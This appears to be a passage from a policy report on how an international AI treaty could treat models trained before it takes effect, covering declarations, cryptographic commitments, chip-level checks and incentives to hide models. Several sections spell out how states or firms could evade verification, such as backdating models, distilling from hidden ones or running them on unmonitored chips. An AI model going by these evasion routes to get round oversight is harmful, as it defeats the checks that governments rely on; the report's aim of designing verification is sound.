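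The missing list of older models is a bigger problem. Suppose inspectors find a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If it predates the treaty, its owner may keep and use it; otherwise, the owner has broken the treaty's central rule. Inspectors would have no list to check the model against, so the owner could claim that it predates the treaty.

### Models already dangerous to run

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the assumption behind this design: "We need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained." If a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe when run, or do a substantial part of AI research by itself, they say governments would have to control its use as well as new training, which would require more intrusive measures than the draft contains. They also note that monitors can tell much more easily whether somebody is making a new model than whether an existing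 one is doing dangerous work.

The treaty's drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence substantially. That judgement now looks out of date. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). By the drafters' reasoning, a treaty signed today would need to control how parties use some existing models, and inspectors could hardly do that without knowing which models exist.

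An appendix to the draft contains something closer to a declaration. In a preparatory stage before the treaty, the United States and China would send each other confidential yearly reports on their "high-consequence AI systems". The reports would describe each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centres, but not its weights or algorithms. Negotiators could turn the final report into a binding initial declaration without much redrafting. They would have to add stored models, since a report organised around operating hardware could easily omit a model that nobody was running.

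### Exempting everything older than a certain date

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. The treaty did not require them to give up their weapons by any particular date, or to declare their nuclear material to inspectors as other members had to.

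The definition worked well as a cut-off because it depended on an explosion, and everyone knew which countries had set one off by 1967. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is public release. If a treaty exempted every model released before a certain date, few people would argue about which ones qualified. But the exemption would not cover the unreleased models that matter most, so their owners would have to declare them under some other rule or hide them. If the treaty instead exempted every model *trained* before the date, it would cover those models too, but inspectors would have to establish when each one was trained.

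A party could then pass off a new model as an old one by changing the date on the file. Testing what the model knows might expose this. If it can describe an election held after the cut-off date, somebody must have trained it after that election, though that training might have been only a small update to an old model. A careful party could also train a new model using only older text, so a model's ignorance of later events does not show that it is as old as its owner says.

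The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate rules for "old" chemical weapons, which are those made before 1925 and those made between 1925 and 1946 that have deteriorated too far to use. States must declare these weapons but face lighter rules for disposing of them. A state can choose not to declare chemical weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985.

The exemption for buried weapons lasts only as long as they "remain buried". An AI treaty could copy this condition by exempting stored models until somebody loaded them onto chips. However, digging up shells takes time and heavy equipment, and outsiders may notice. A party could load a stored model in hours, and inspectors would not know to watch for a model they did not know existed.

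The category of old chemical weapons seems a better guide. A rusted-through shell is still a chemical weapon, but it adds little to a country's military strength. A treaty could similarly apply lighter rules to models that perform worse than ones anyone can download. Inspectors would measure what a model can do now, so they would not need to establish when its developer trained it. They would still need the party to declare the model and let them test it.

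### Exempting only what a party declares

In the Washington Naval Treaty, five powers agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and other large warships). The treaty lists the 70 ships they could keep by name, with the tonnage of each. The United States, the British Empire and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, finished or under construction. Scher and colleagues point out that the treaty also names the ships to be scrapped.

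The named list allowed exceptions to the general limits. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons, but Britain kept HMS Hood, which the treaty lists at 41,200 tons. The powers could rebuild the ships on the list only to protect them against air or submarine attack, and could add no more than 3,000 tons to each. MIRI's draft similarly lets people use a model that is over the limit but allows only small changes to it. Unlike the naval treaty, however, the draft does not list which models qualify.

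A list for AI could be fairly short, at least for publicly known models. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ operations, about as many as the ships listed in 1922. The number of models has certainly grown since their count, and private checkpoints and fine-tuned versions would add many more. With such a list, an inspector who found a large model would check whether it was listed, not when it was trained. If it was missing, the party could not defend itself by saying that the model was old.

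A list of existing models only works if each entry identifies one particular set of weights. Otherwise, a party could list a model called "Research-7" before finishing, or even starting, its training, and fill the entry later with something much better. Britain could not have done this with HMS Hood, because other navies would have noticed a bigger ship of the same name. The treaty would therefore have to tie each entry to the exact contents of a file on the day of the declaration, for example with a cryptographic commitment.

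The American plan for the Washington conference would have scrapped the Japanese battleship Mutsu as incomplete. Japan replied that the ship had entered service in October 1921, a few weeks before the conference opened, and refused to give it up. To keep the balance, the powers agreed that the United States could finish two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones. An AI firm could similarly dispute whether a model is complete when it has finished its main training run but not its fine-tuning.

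A closed list also penalizes honest mistakes. If an engineer finds a forgotten checkpoint a year after the list closes, the party possesses an illegal model, and its safest option may be to delete the file and say nothing. A treaty that used such a list would need a lenient procedure for late additions.

### Giving older models more time

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111, providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, but its proposed changes to Article 111 concerned other kinds of AI system and would not change the 2027 deadline.

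Article 111 gives providers two years to write documentation and adopt safety procedures for older models they built without either. It does not require them to submit a list of their older models. Some of the missing information may no longer exist. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission accepts that providers may be unable to retrain an older model or recover every detail about its training data, and asks them to disclose and justify the gaps.

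Because the Act applies to models on the European market, a provider can avoid the deadline by withdrawing an old model from sale. That suits a law about products, but in a treaty it would let a firm keep the weights and use the model internally without ever declaring it. Negotiators who wanted a transition period would therefore do better to require a list of models at the start and allow extra time only for documentation and testing, since a firm can list its models in weeks even if it needs two years to describe them properly.

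### Retiring the largest models

The Chemical Weapons Convention required each member to declare its stockpile within 30 days and destroy it within ten years, though it allowed extensions. The United States didn't finish until July 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect. Under a rule like this, a party must destroy whatever it lists in its initial declaration, so it has a strong reason to leave things out, as Syria did with part of its arsenal.

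Retirement also requires a more detailed declaration than the other four options, because the declaration has to list every copy. Inspectors cannot show that no copy is missing from the list, and no treaty could retire a model whose weights the public has already downloaded.

A party could also preserve much of a model's value before deleting it. The naval treaty let the United States convert two unfinished battlecruisers, Lexington and Saratoga, into aircraft carriers. An AI developer could similarly use the outputs of a model due for deletion to train a smaller one under the limit. A treaty would have to ban this explicitly, starting before the deletion deadline.

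Governments could settle for ending a model's use. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. A company can reverse a release by shutting down the public service, which anyone can check, but it still has the weights. Shutting down the service might be enough to stop criminals from misusing the model through it, but it would not reassure a rival government that feared what the developer itself might do.

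### What a party gains by hiding a model

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of rule can affect honesty. Suppose that a party is deciding whether to declare a model, and that being caught with an undeclared one would cost it 200 units of value in sanctions and lost trust. If *p* is the chance of getting caught:

gain from hiding = value of the model in secret use − 200 × *p*

The table compares two hypothetical models under two of the options. One is a commercial chatbot, which is worth little to its owner unless customers can use it. The other is a government's secret model for breaking into computer networks, which is just as useful hidden as declared. Disclosure has drawbacks in both cases. As Daley notes, the access that reassures other countries can also show them weaknesses to exploit. The drawbacks are greater for the secret model, since rivals would learn what it can do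 and improve their defences.

| | Commercial model | Secret cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Value if declared and kept | 100 | 80 |
| Value in secret use | 20 | 80 |
| Cost of disclosure | 10 | 60 |
| Gain from declaring, if declared models are exempt | 90 | 20 |
| Gain from declaring, if the party must then retire the model | −10 | −60 |
| Hiding pays under the exemption if *p* is below | never | 30% |
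| Hiding pays under retirement if *p* is below | 15% | 70% |

The owner of the commercial model does better by declaring it under the exemption, even if inspectors have no chance of finding it. Under retirement, the owner would declare it only if the expected chance of getting caught was at least 15%. The real chance may be lower, because the model fits on a portable drive. If it was 5%, the penalty would have to rise from 200 units to 600 to deter hiding.

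The owner of the secret model might hide it whether or not the treaty exempts existing models. An exemption lowers the detection chance inspectors need from 70% to 30%, which helps, but probably not enough. Other parties would worry most about military and intelligence models, and permission to keep these is worth less to governments that already planned to use them in secret.

Exempting every old model, declared or not, would work worse than exempting only declared ones. The firm could sell its chatbot without declaring it and keep all 100 units instead of 90. The exemption would reveal no undeclared models, because an owner would gain nothing by declaring one.

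Governments could make retirement more attractive by paying for it. Compensation of a little over 30 units would persuade the commercial owner to declare even with no chance of detection. In the United States, the government can take private property for public purposes if it pays for it, and Scher and colleagues mention this as a legal route for moving chips into monitored facilities. The same approach might work for model weights, but the secret model's owner, which is the government itself, would want at least 140 units.

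These numbers are invented, and different ones would change the percentages a lot. The order of the options depends less on them, because a party that values a model and dislikes disclosure will always be more willing to declare the model if it can keep it than if it must give it up.

### The rush before the cut-off

If a treaty exempts existing models, developers will want to have as many good ones as possible before the cut-off date. MIRI's draft sets that date at entry into force, which can come long after signature. The gap was eighteen months for the Washington Naval Treaty and more than four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In eighteen months, the hypothetical firm with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for almost nineteen training runs of 10²⁶. Even a six-week delay would be useful to a developer, because this firm could complete one such run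 in that time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after its cut-off date, so no government could rush to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, could join only as a state without nuclear weapons and has never done so.

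An AI treaty could also set its cut-off in the past, which would prevent a rush to train models before the deadline. But developers would have trained some models lawfully between that date and the signing. Their owners would lose the exemption, so they would have a strong reason to claim that the models were older, and inspectors are badly equipped to detect false dates. A compromise would be to announce the cut-off on the day it takes effect. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, did something like this in 1921, when he opened the Washington conference by proposing an immediate halt to building capital ships and naming the ones to scrap.

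Developers do not always rush to release models before a cut-off. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later, both just after the EU's cut-off. Releasing both a week earlier could have given it two more years to comply. Evidently it did not think the extra time was worth hurrying for, presumably because the EU's rules mostly require documentation and safety procedures. A permanent ban on training better models would be a much stronger reason to hurry.

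Amodei's proposed waiting period would create a smaller version of the same problem. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. If the wait runs from the end of training, a company could shorten it by recording an earlier end date. An evaluator who was on site when training ended could catch this, but not for a model that the company finished before the evaluator arrived.

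### Who keeps the lead?

Exempting existing models would also preserve the ranking of AI developers as of the cut-off date, because a ban on large training runs would stop companies that are behind from catching up by training better models. The countries with the best models would keep them, and other countries would have to promise not to make any as good.

Earlier treaties suggest that this can cause lasting resentment. In 1922, Japan accepted a limit on its capital ships of about three-fifths of the American or British tonnage, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. India has long objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminates between countries that tested early and those that did not.

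MIRI's draft would give its first two members, the United States and China, a veto over the technical body's decisions. Under the draft, parties would also not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed. Any country could keep using open-weight models, which reduces the inequality. The leaders' advantage would come from models they had never released, and without a list of those models, nobody else would know how large that advantage was.

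The leading countries might not join a treaty unless it grandfathers their existing models. Daley points out that a country expecting a durable and decisive lead would not even want to warn its rivals of its training runs. It would be less willing still to delete its best models. Similarly, the five nuclear powers would hardly have signed a treaty in 1968 that required them to disarm by a fixed date.

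A treaty could make the advantage temporary by letting parties keep their declared models for, say, five years and then requiring them to retire the most dangerous ones. By then the other parties would know what each model was and might have tested it. The owner could still keep a secret copy, but could no longer hide that the model existed. But a party would know about the retirement when it made its initial declaration, and might leave its best model off the list to avoid it.

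## What could make up for a baseline that cannot be verified?

If inspectors cannot show that a declaration is complete, governments can still make an omission riskier and a hidden model less useful. Before treaty negotiations begin, they could preserve today's records in a form that nobody can alter later. Once the treaty takes effect, they could control which models run on most AI chips and make it easier for parties and their staff to reveal anything the initial declaration left out.

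### Dating a file without revealing it

A developer can prove that it held a certain file on a certain date without showing the file to anyone at the time. It uses a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same one. The published string is a cryptographic commitment. A developer could commit to its whole archive as follows:

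1. It gathers its weights, checkpoints and job logs.
2. It attaches a secret random number to each file and hashes the two together. Without the random number, a rival with a stolen copy could hash it and learn whether the developer had included that file.
3. It hashes the results together in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one string is left.
4. It publishes that string and the number of files somewhere it cannot later edit, such as a newspaper or the records of several governments.
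5. Years later, it gives inspectors a file, the file's random number and the neighbouring hashes. They repeat the calculation and check that they reach the published string.

This takes little computation. At a gigabyte a second, a computer could hash the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro in under 25 minutes. To check one file in an archive of a million, inspectors would need only 20 neighbouring hashes, and they would learn nothing about the other files. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, so it would be prudent to publish two strings made with unrelated hash functions, which would force a forger to break both.

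The developer does have to reveal the file to the inspectors in the last step. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing this in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' agreement, and each side might keep the right to wipe the machines. Inspectors could test a model there without taking a copy home. Construction could start now, but Harack and colleagues say some security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

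### What a commitment proves

A successful opening proves that the file existed by the date of publication and has not changed since, though the file could be much older. It could also be false, since a developer can commit to an invented job log as easily as to a real one. The commitment also does not cover files that the developer left out of the archive, so it cannot show that a declaration is complete.

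Early commitments help verify completeness indirectly. Suppose a firm commits to its job logs every week, starting years before a treaty. If it later decides to hide a training run, the original log entry is already fixed. To keep the run out of the committed logs, the firm would have had to falsify them in the week of the run, before it knew what the treaty would cover. South Africa's uranium clerks had little reason to write with inspectors in mind, and early commitments would preserve records made in similar conditions.

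Commitments could also settle disputes about a model's age. A treaty could treat a model as new unless it had a commitment from before the cut-off date. If inspectors then found an unlisted model above the limit for new training, its owner could not defend it just by claiming it was old. A party planning to hide a model would have to either leave it out of the archive and lose that defence, or include it under a false description and risk inspectors opening that entry.

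This only works if each party has a single archive and inspectors choose which entries to open. Otherwise, a firm could commit to several versions of its history and open the most convenient one. Honest firms would also need some protection, because a firm that lost a random number or had a file become corrupted could no longer open the corresponding entry.

Governments could agree on a common format without waiting for a treaty. At their summit in May 2026, the United States and China decided to hold government talks on AI. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended using such talks to prepare verification measures.

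### Registers and deposits

Commitments are useful only if the files survive, so governments would also have to require developers to keep the files. Extending the existing European and American rules to job logs would cost little, since logs take up little space. Keeping every checkpoint would cost far more, so governments might reasonably require only a few from each large run.

A confidential national register would give inspectors something to compare with the declaration. If a firm had registered a model in 2026 and its government's 2028 declaration left the model out, somebody would have to explain the difference. China already has part of such a register. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, Chinese regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing of models. But China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the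 public, so a model that a firm uses only internally can stay off the register, as presumably would a military model.

A government could also edit its own register before a treaty took effect. To prevent this, it could regularly give the other governments a cryptographic commitment to the register's contents. They would learn nothing about the models, but they could later check that no entry had disappeared.

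The most demanding option is to deposit a copy of the weights with a trusted third party. Software companies already do this with source code, so that a customer can still maintain a program if the supplier goes bankrupt. A deposit would survive a fire at the developer's data centre, and inspectors could use it to test whether an unlisted model descends from a listed one. But a hundred models the size of K3.1 Pro would take up only 140 terabytes, so a thief could steal most of the world's best models by taking a handful of large hard drives. The developer could encrypt its deposit and split the key between itself, its government and the treaty's inspectors, so that none of them could open it alone.

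| Measure | Status in 2026 | How it could help with an omitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Routine in software; hosting sites show hashes for many open-weight models | Its owner could not invent an old date for it |
| Duty to keep records | In law or voluntary codes, mostly for documentation | Inspectors would have more files to search |
| Confidential register | Mandatory registration in China, for public services | An earlier entry could contradict the declaration |
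| Deposit of weights | Commercial practice for source code; not part of the EU, California or New York rules | Inspectors could test whether it came from a deposited model |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the United States and China all have some form of self-reporting by developers, and that this does not replace outside checks. All four measures depend on what a party chooses to submit. They would work best against a firm that had no reason to lie until later, and worst against a secret state programme that had never recorded anything outside the programme itself.

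### Letting monitored chips run only declared models

After a treaty takes effect, inspectors could try to control what a hidden model can do without knowing where it is. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the example of a rule that nobody may use an AI system, even internally, until it is on an approved list. The operator of a monitored data centre would load only models whose hash, or "fingerprint", was on that list.

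Harack and colleagues describe a model registry that could hold these fingerprints, along with each model's maker, test results and training compute, including the compute of any earlier models that went into it. The registry would need constant updating because fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its fingerprint. A firm that updates its chatbot weekly would need a new entry each week.

Inspectors then have to check that the weights on the chips are the ones on the list. They could do this in several ways.

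**Signed reports from the chip.** Some AI chips, including the H100, support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it. These chips can also measure the software they have loaded and sign a report of the result with a secret key built into the hardware. With suitable software, the report could include the model's fingerprint. Chips could also keep a permanent log of every model they have loaded, which inspectors could read later. Both methods depend on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could sign false reports.

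**Recording and re-running.** Inspectors could randomly sample answers from the traffic records proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. In the neutral data centre, they would give the declared model the same questions and random settings, and check whether it produced the same answers.

**Timed challenges.** Inspectors could send a chip a puzzle that it can solve quickly only if the declared weights are already in its memory, though nobody has yet designed a suitable puzzle. Harack and colleagues suggest a time limit of about 50 milliseconds. An H100 running a different model would miss that deadline because it would first have to load the declared one, and filling its 80 gigabytes of memory at 64 gigabytes a second takes more than a second. Inspectors would challenge every declared chip at once so that the chips couldn't answer for each other.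 A cheater could keep undeclared chips ready to answer instead, but someone with undeclared chips could simply run the hidden model on those.

Re-running a sample is good at catching sustained use but not brief use. Suppose a firm with 100,000 monitored H100s secretly uses 24 of them, or 0.024%, to run an undeclared model. If inspectors checked 35 randomly chosen moments of chip time a day, they would have a 95% chance of catching the model within a year. If the firm ran it for only one day, the chance would be under 1%.

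Limits on data traffic might help as well. Scher and Thiergart propose connecting a group of, say, 128 chips closely but giving the group only a slow link to the outside. The chips could still run a model that answers questions in text, but they could not take part in a large training run. Harack and colleagues think the link might have to be as slow as one megabit a second. At that speed, it would take about 130 days to send in a model the size of K3.1 Pro. A limit meant to prevent training would therefore also stop people from loading an unlisted model over the network, though inspectors would still have to watch for somebody carrying one in on a drive.

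### How ready is the technology?

Published judgements of confidential computing differ, partly because they assume different opponents. Lawfare reports that OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has tested it with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and argues that the approach could be applied at scale today. That may well be right for a company that wants to cooperate with a regulator. But a government that controls the building and wants to cheat can take its time attacking the chips, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand such attacks.

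Harack and colleagues rate rules on data centre computing as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expect that adding new security features to chips would take several years, since manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and owners would have to replace their old ones. They say separate devices on network equipment might take only several months of focused work to build and install, but acknowledge many unanswered questions about cost and difficulty. Scher and Thiergart describe another device, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each existing chip, and think one version could be ready for installation in under two years.

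### How many unmonitored chips would be enough?

A ban on unlisted models in monitored data centres does not cover chips elsewhere. Harack and colleagues say their schemes are not designed to prove anything about how people use ungoverned computing. A party with a hidden model would therefore want to know how much it could do with the chips inspectors had missed.

As a rough example, a single copy of K3.1 Pro fits on 24 H100s, which could generate about 5,700 tokens a second at 5% utilisation. Suppose that an AI agent (the model working through a task by itself) writes 50 tokens a second.

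| Unmonitored H100s | Copies of the weights | Tokens a day | Agents working at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 0.5 billion | 110 |
| 240 | 10 | 5 billion | 1,100 |
| 2,400 | 100 | 49 billion | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 416 | 205 billion | 47,000 |

The true numbers of agents could be several times lower, because agents also use computing power to read files and the results of their work. Better software might raise the numbers again. Even so, a few thousand chips could support a sizeable automated research programme.

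*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to enforce AI agreements, uses 10,000 H100s as a scale at which outsiders can detect a hidden facility. It says this figure comes from a single analysis that does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that deliberate concealment needs more study. If 10,000 turned out to be the practical limit, a party could run tens of thousands of agents in a smaller facility without outsiders detecting it.

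Inspectors would do better to track the chips, which Scher and Thiergart prefer to searching for secret data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and what for, and covers only methods that could be in place within about a year. But the tracking would have to be extremely thorough. If a country had a million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99%, the remaining 10,000 would be enough for the last row of the table. If they accounted for 99.9%, the remaining 1,000 could still run about 40 copies.

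The definition of a significant cluster also matters. MIRI's draft treaty requires parties to register clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s do not have enough memory for K3.1 Pro, but six of Nvidia's newer B300 chips do, with at least 1.6 terabytes between them. Those six chips have only about as much computing power as 14 H100s, so they would not have to be registered. A limit based on memory as well as computing power would close that gap. Gaming hardware is harder to deal with, since about fifty high-end cards with 32 gigabytes each could also hold the model, though they would run it slowly. Harack and colleagues mention powerful consumer cards as a caveat to controlling AI through specialised chips.

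### Can a hidden model help to build a declared one?

A party might also use a hidden model to improve one that it is allowed to run. The simplest way would be to continue training the hidden model and declare the result as new. Harack and colleagues sensibly propose that a developer who says it is training a new model should have to start from random weights drawn from a source that inspectors can check. Inspectors would then compare the first saved weights with that source, and a hidden model's weights would not match.

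This does not stop distillation, because a distilled model also starts from random weights. Harack and colleagues consider requiring developers to prove that their data did not come from another model. To check such proofs, inspectors would need to track the outputs of all large models, which Harack and colleagues call a "gargantuan and probably infeasible task". They think it is more practical to assume that developers will distill models, and to set limits based on what models can do. Inspectors would then judge the declared model on its abilities, without having to find out where those came from.

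### Getting omissions onto the list later

Some parties will find a forgotten checkpoint after the declaration deadline. An AI treaty could give every party a set period, such as six months, to correct its initial declaration without penalty. The IAEA seems to have done something similar when it accepted South Africa's late uranium finds as corrections.

A permanent amnesty would create a different problem, because a party could hide a model and declare it only when inspectors were close to finding it. In the earlier example of a government's secret cyber model, under a treaty that exempts declared models, hiding it was the better choice if the chance of getting caught was below 30%. If the government got a warning half the time and could then declare the model late, it would lose only 60 units from disclosure in those cases, instead of 200 from the penalty. Hiding would then be the better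 choice if that chance was below about 46%.

The treaty should therefore end the amnesty for a model once inspectors have asked about it or the site where it is stored. After the first six months, a voluntary late declaration could carry a small penalty, well below the penalty for getting caught. An old commitment would help an honest party here too, since it could show that the forgotten checkpoint predated the treaty.

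Inspectors also need a right to visit places that are not on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but no member did so in its first 25 years. The inspected state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. That is easily long enough to remove a drive, though it may be too short to clear out a chemical plant. Challenge inspections would be more useful for finding unregistered chips, which are bulky and need power and cooling. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked on site and could question staff would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. That argument is much weaker for a model that somebody trained earlier and stored as a file.

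To find hidden stored files, inspectors would mostly depend on people who know about them coming forward. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden model has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 87%. If only three know, it is 6%, rising to 26% over five years. Rewards, legal protection and a safe place to live abroad could raise each person's 2% chance. Protection would have to cover former staff too, because many of those who trained an old model will have left before the treaty begins.

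According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, such protection can also let employees credibly confirm what their employer says. Senior engineers could sign a statement each year that they know of no omissions from the initial declaration. A signature would prove little by itself, but an engineer might be less willing to sign a false statement than to stay silent about an omission. Harack and colleagues think staff-based measures can start comparatively quickly but are too unreliable to support an agreement alone.

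### Do the main proposals cover older models?

Harack and colleagues judge five families of agreement under deliberately difficult assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, that better methods may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to regulate even that work.

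| Type of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge or chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

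The closest case to an initial declaration of models that Harack and colleagues discuss is a state's promise to share all its research of a certain kind. They say it might be impossible to know whether the state had done other research in secret. They suggest showing that every possible source of the information is covered, or comparing several kinds of evidence that would be hard to falsify together. For AI models, the first approach would require monitoring that began before the models were trained.

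They address older models most directly in a footnote about how rules should treat models from unverified hardware. One option is to bar regulated chips from running any model that inspectors cannot trace to verified training. They call this strict division conceptually simple and politically defensible, but doubt that it would be practical when so many people use open models. It would also exclude every model in use on the day the treaty began. A treaty could make a one-time exception for a list of those models, but that list would be the same unverified baseline.

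Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They discuss how to turn AI policy goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and group the ways of checking them into oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and call for more research and testing with authorities and industry in both countries. The paper's summary does not mention models that predate an agreement.

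Their emphasis on checkable claims suggests that the treaty should rely on statements like "These chips ran only listed models last month", which inspectors may be able to check within a few years, rather than "We have no other models", which nobody can check. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, arguing that systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and that the developer need not be the only one to hold them.

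### Is it worth the cost?

A sceptic could argue that these measures would burden honest parties and miss the cheats. Firms that follow the rules would have to open their archives, register every update and let outsiders monitor their chips, while a government with a secret model would run it on a few dozen chips in a basement. Better compression and software might also reduce the number of chips needed. If they halved it each year, a model that needs 24 H100s today would need three after three years. The government could also use the hidden model to train a smaller one that kept its most dangerous skills.

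Verification also risks exposing sensitive information. Harack and colleagues give the example of an inspector who learns how to hide from a military model by testing whether it recognises a particular camouflage pattern. They also note that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned to attack his government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that others could use verification tools to cause harm, and that publishing research on them could help evaders. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the talks between Washington and Beijing as vulnerable to similar concerns about access, verification and security.

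Some of the secrecy problems have partial solutions. Software in a neutral data centre could run the tests and release only the result. Inspectors could also check military computing after a delay, when the information is less sensitive, or monitor sealed groups of chips without knowing where the chips are. None of these methods is ready to withstand a determined state opponent, and a government might reasonably refuse to trust them with its military secrets.

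There is no comparable technical answer to a model run on a few hidden chips, but rivals might be able to offset it with their much greater computing capacity. A party confined to 24 hidden chips could run about a hundred agents, while its rivals could openly run millions on their monitored chips. If the hidden agents were searching for software weaknesses, the rivals could use some of their own agents to find and repair those weaknesses first. This would work less well against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a few good answers might be enough and defences take much longer to prepare. It would also fail if the hidden model was far better than any the rivals were allowed to run.
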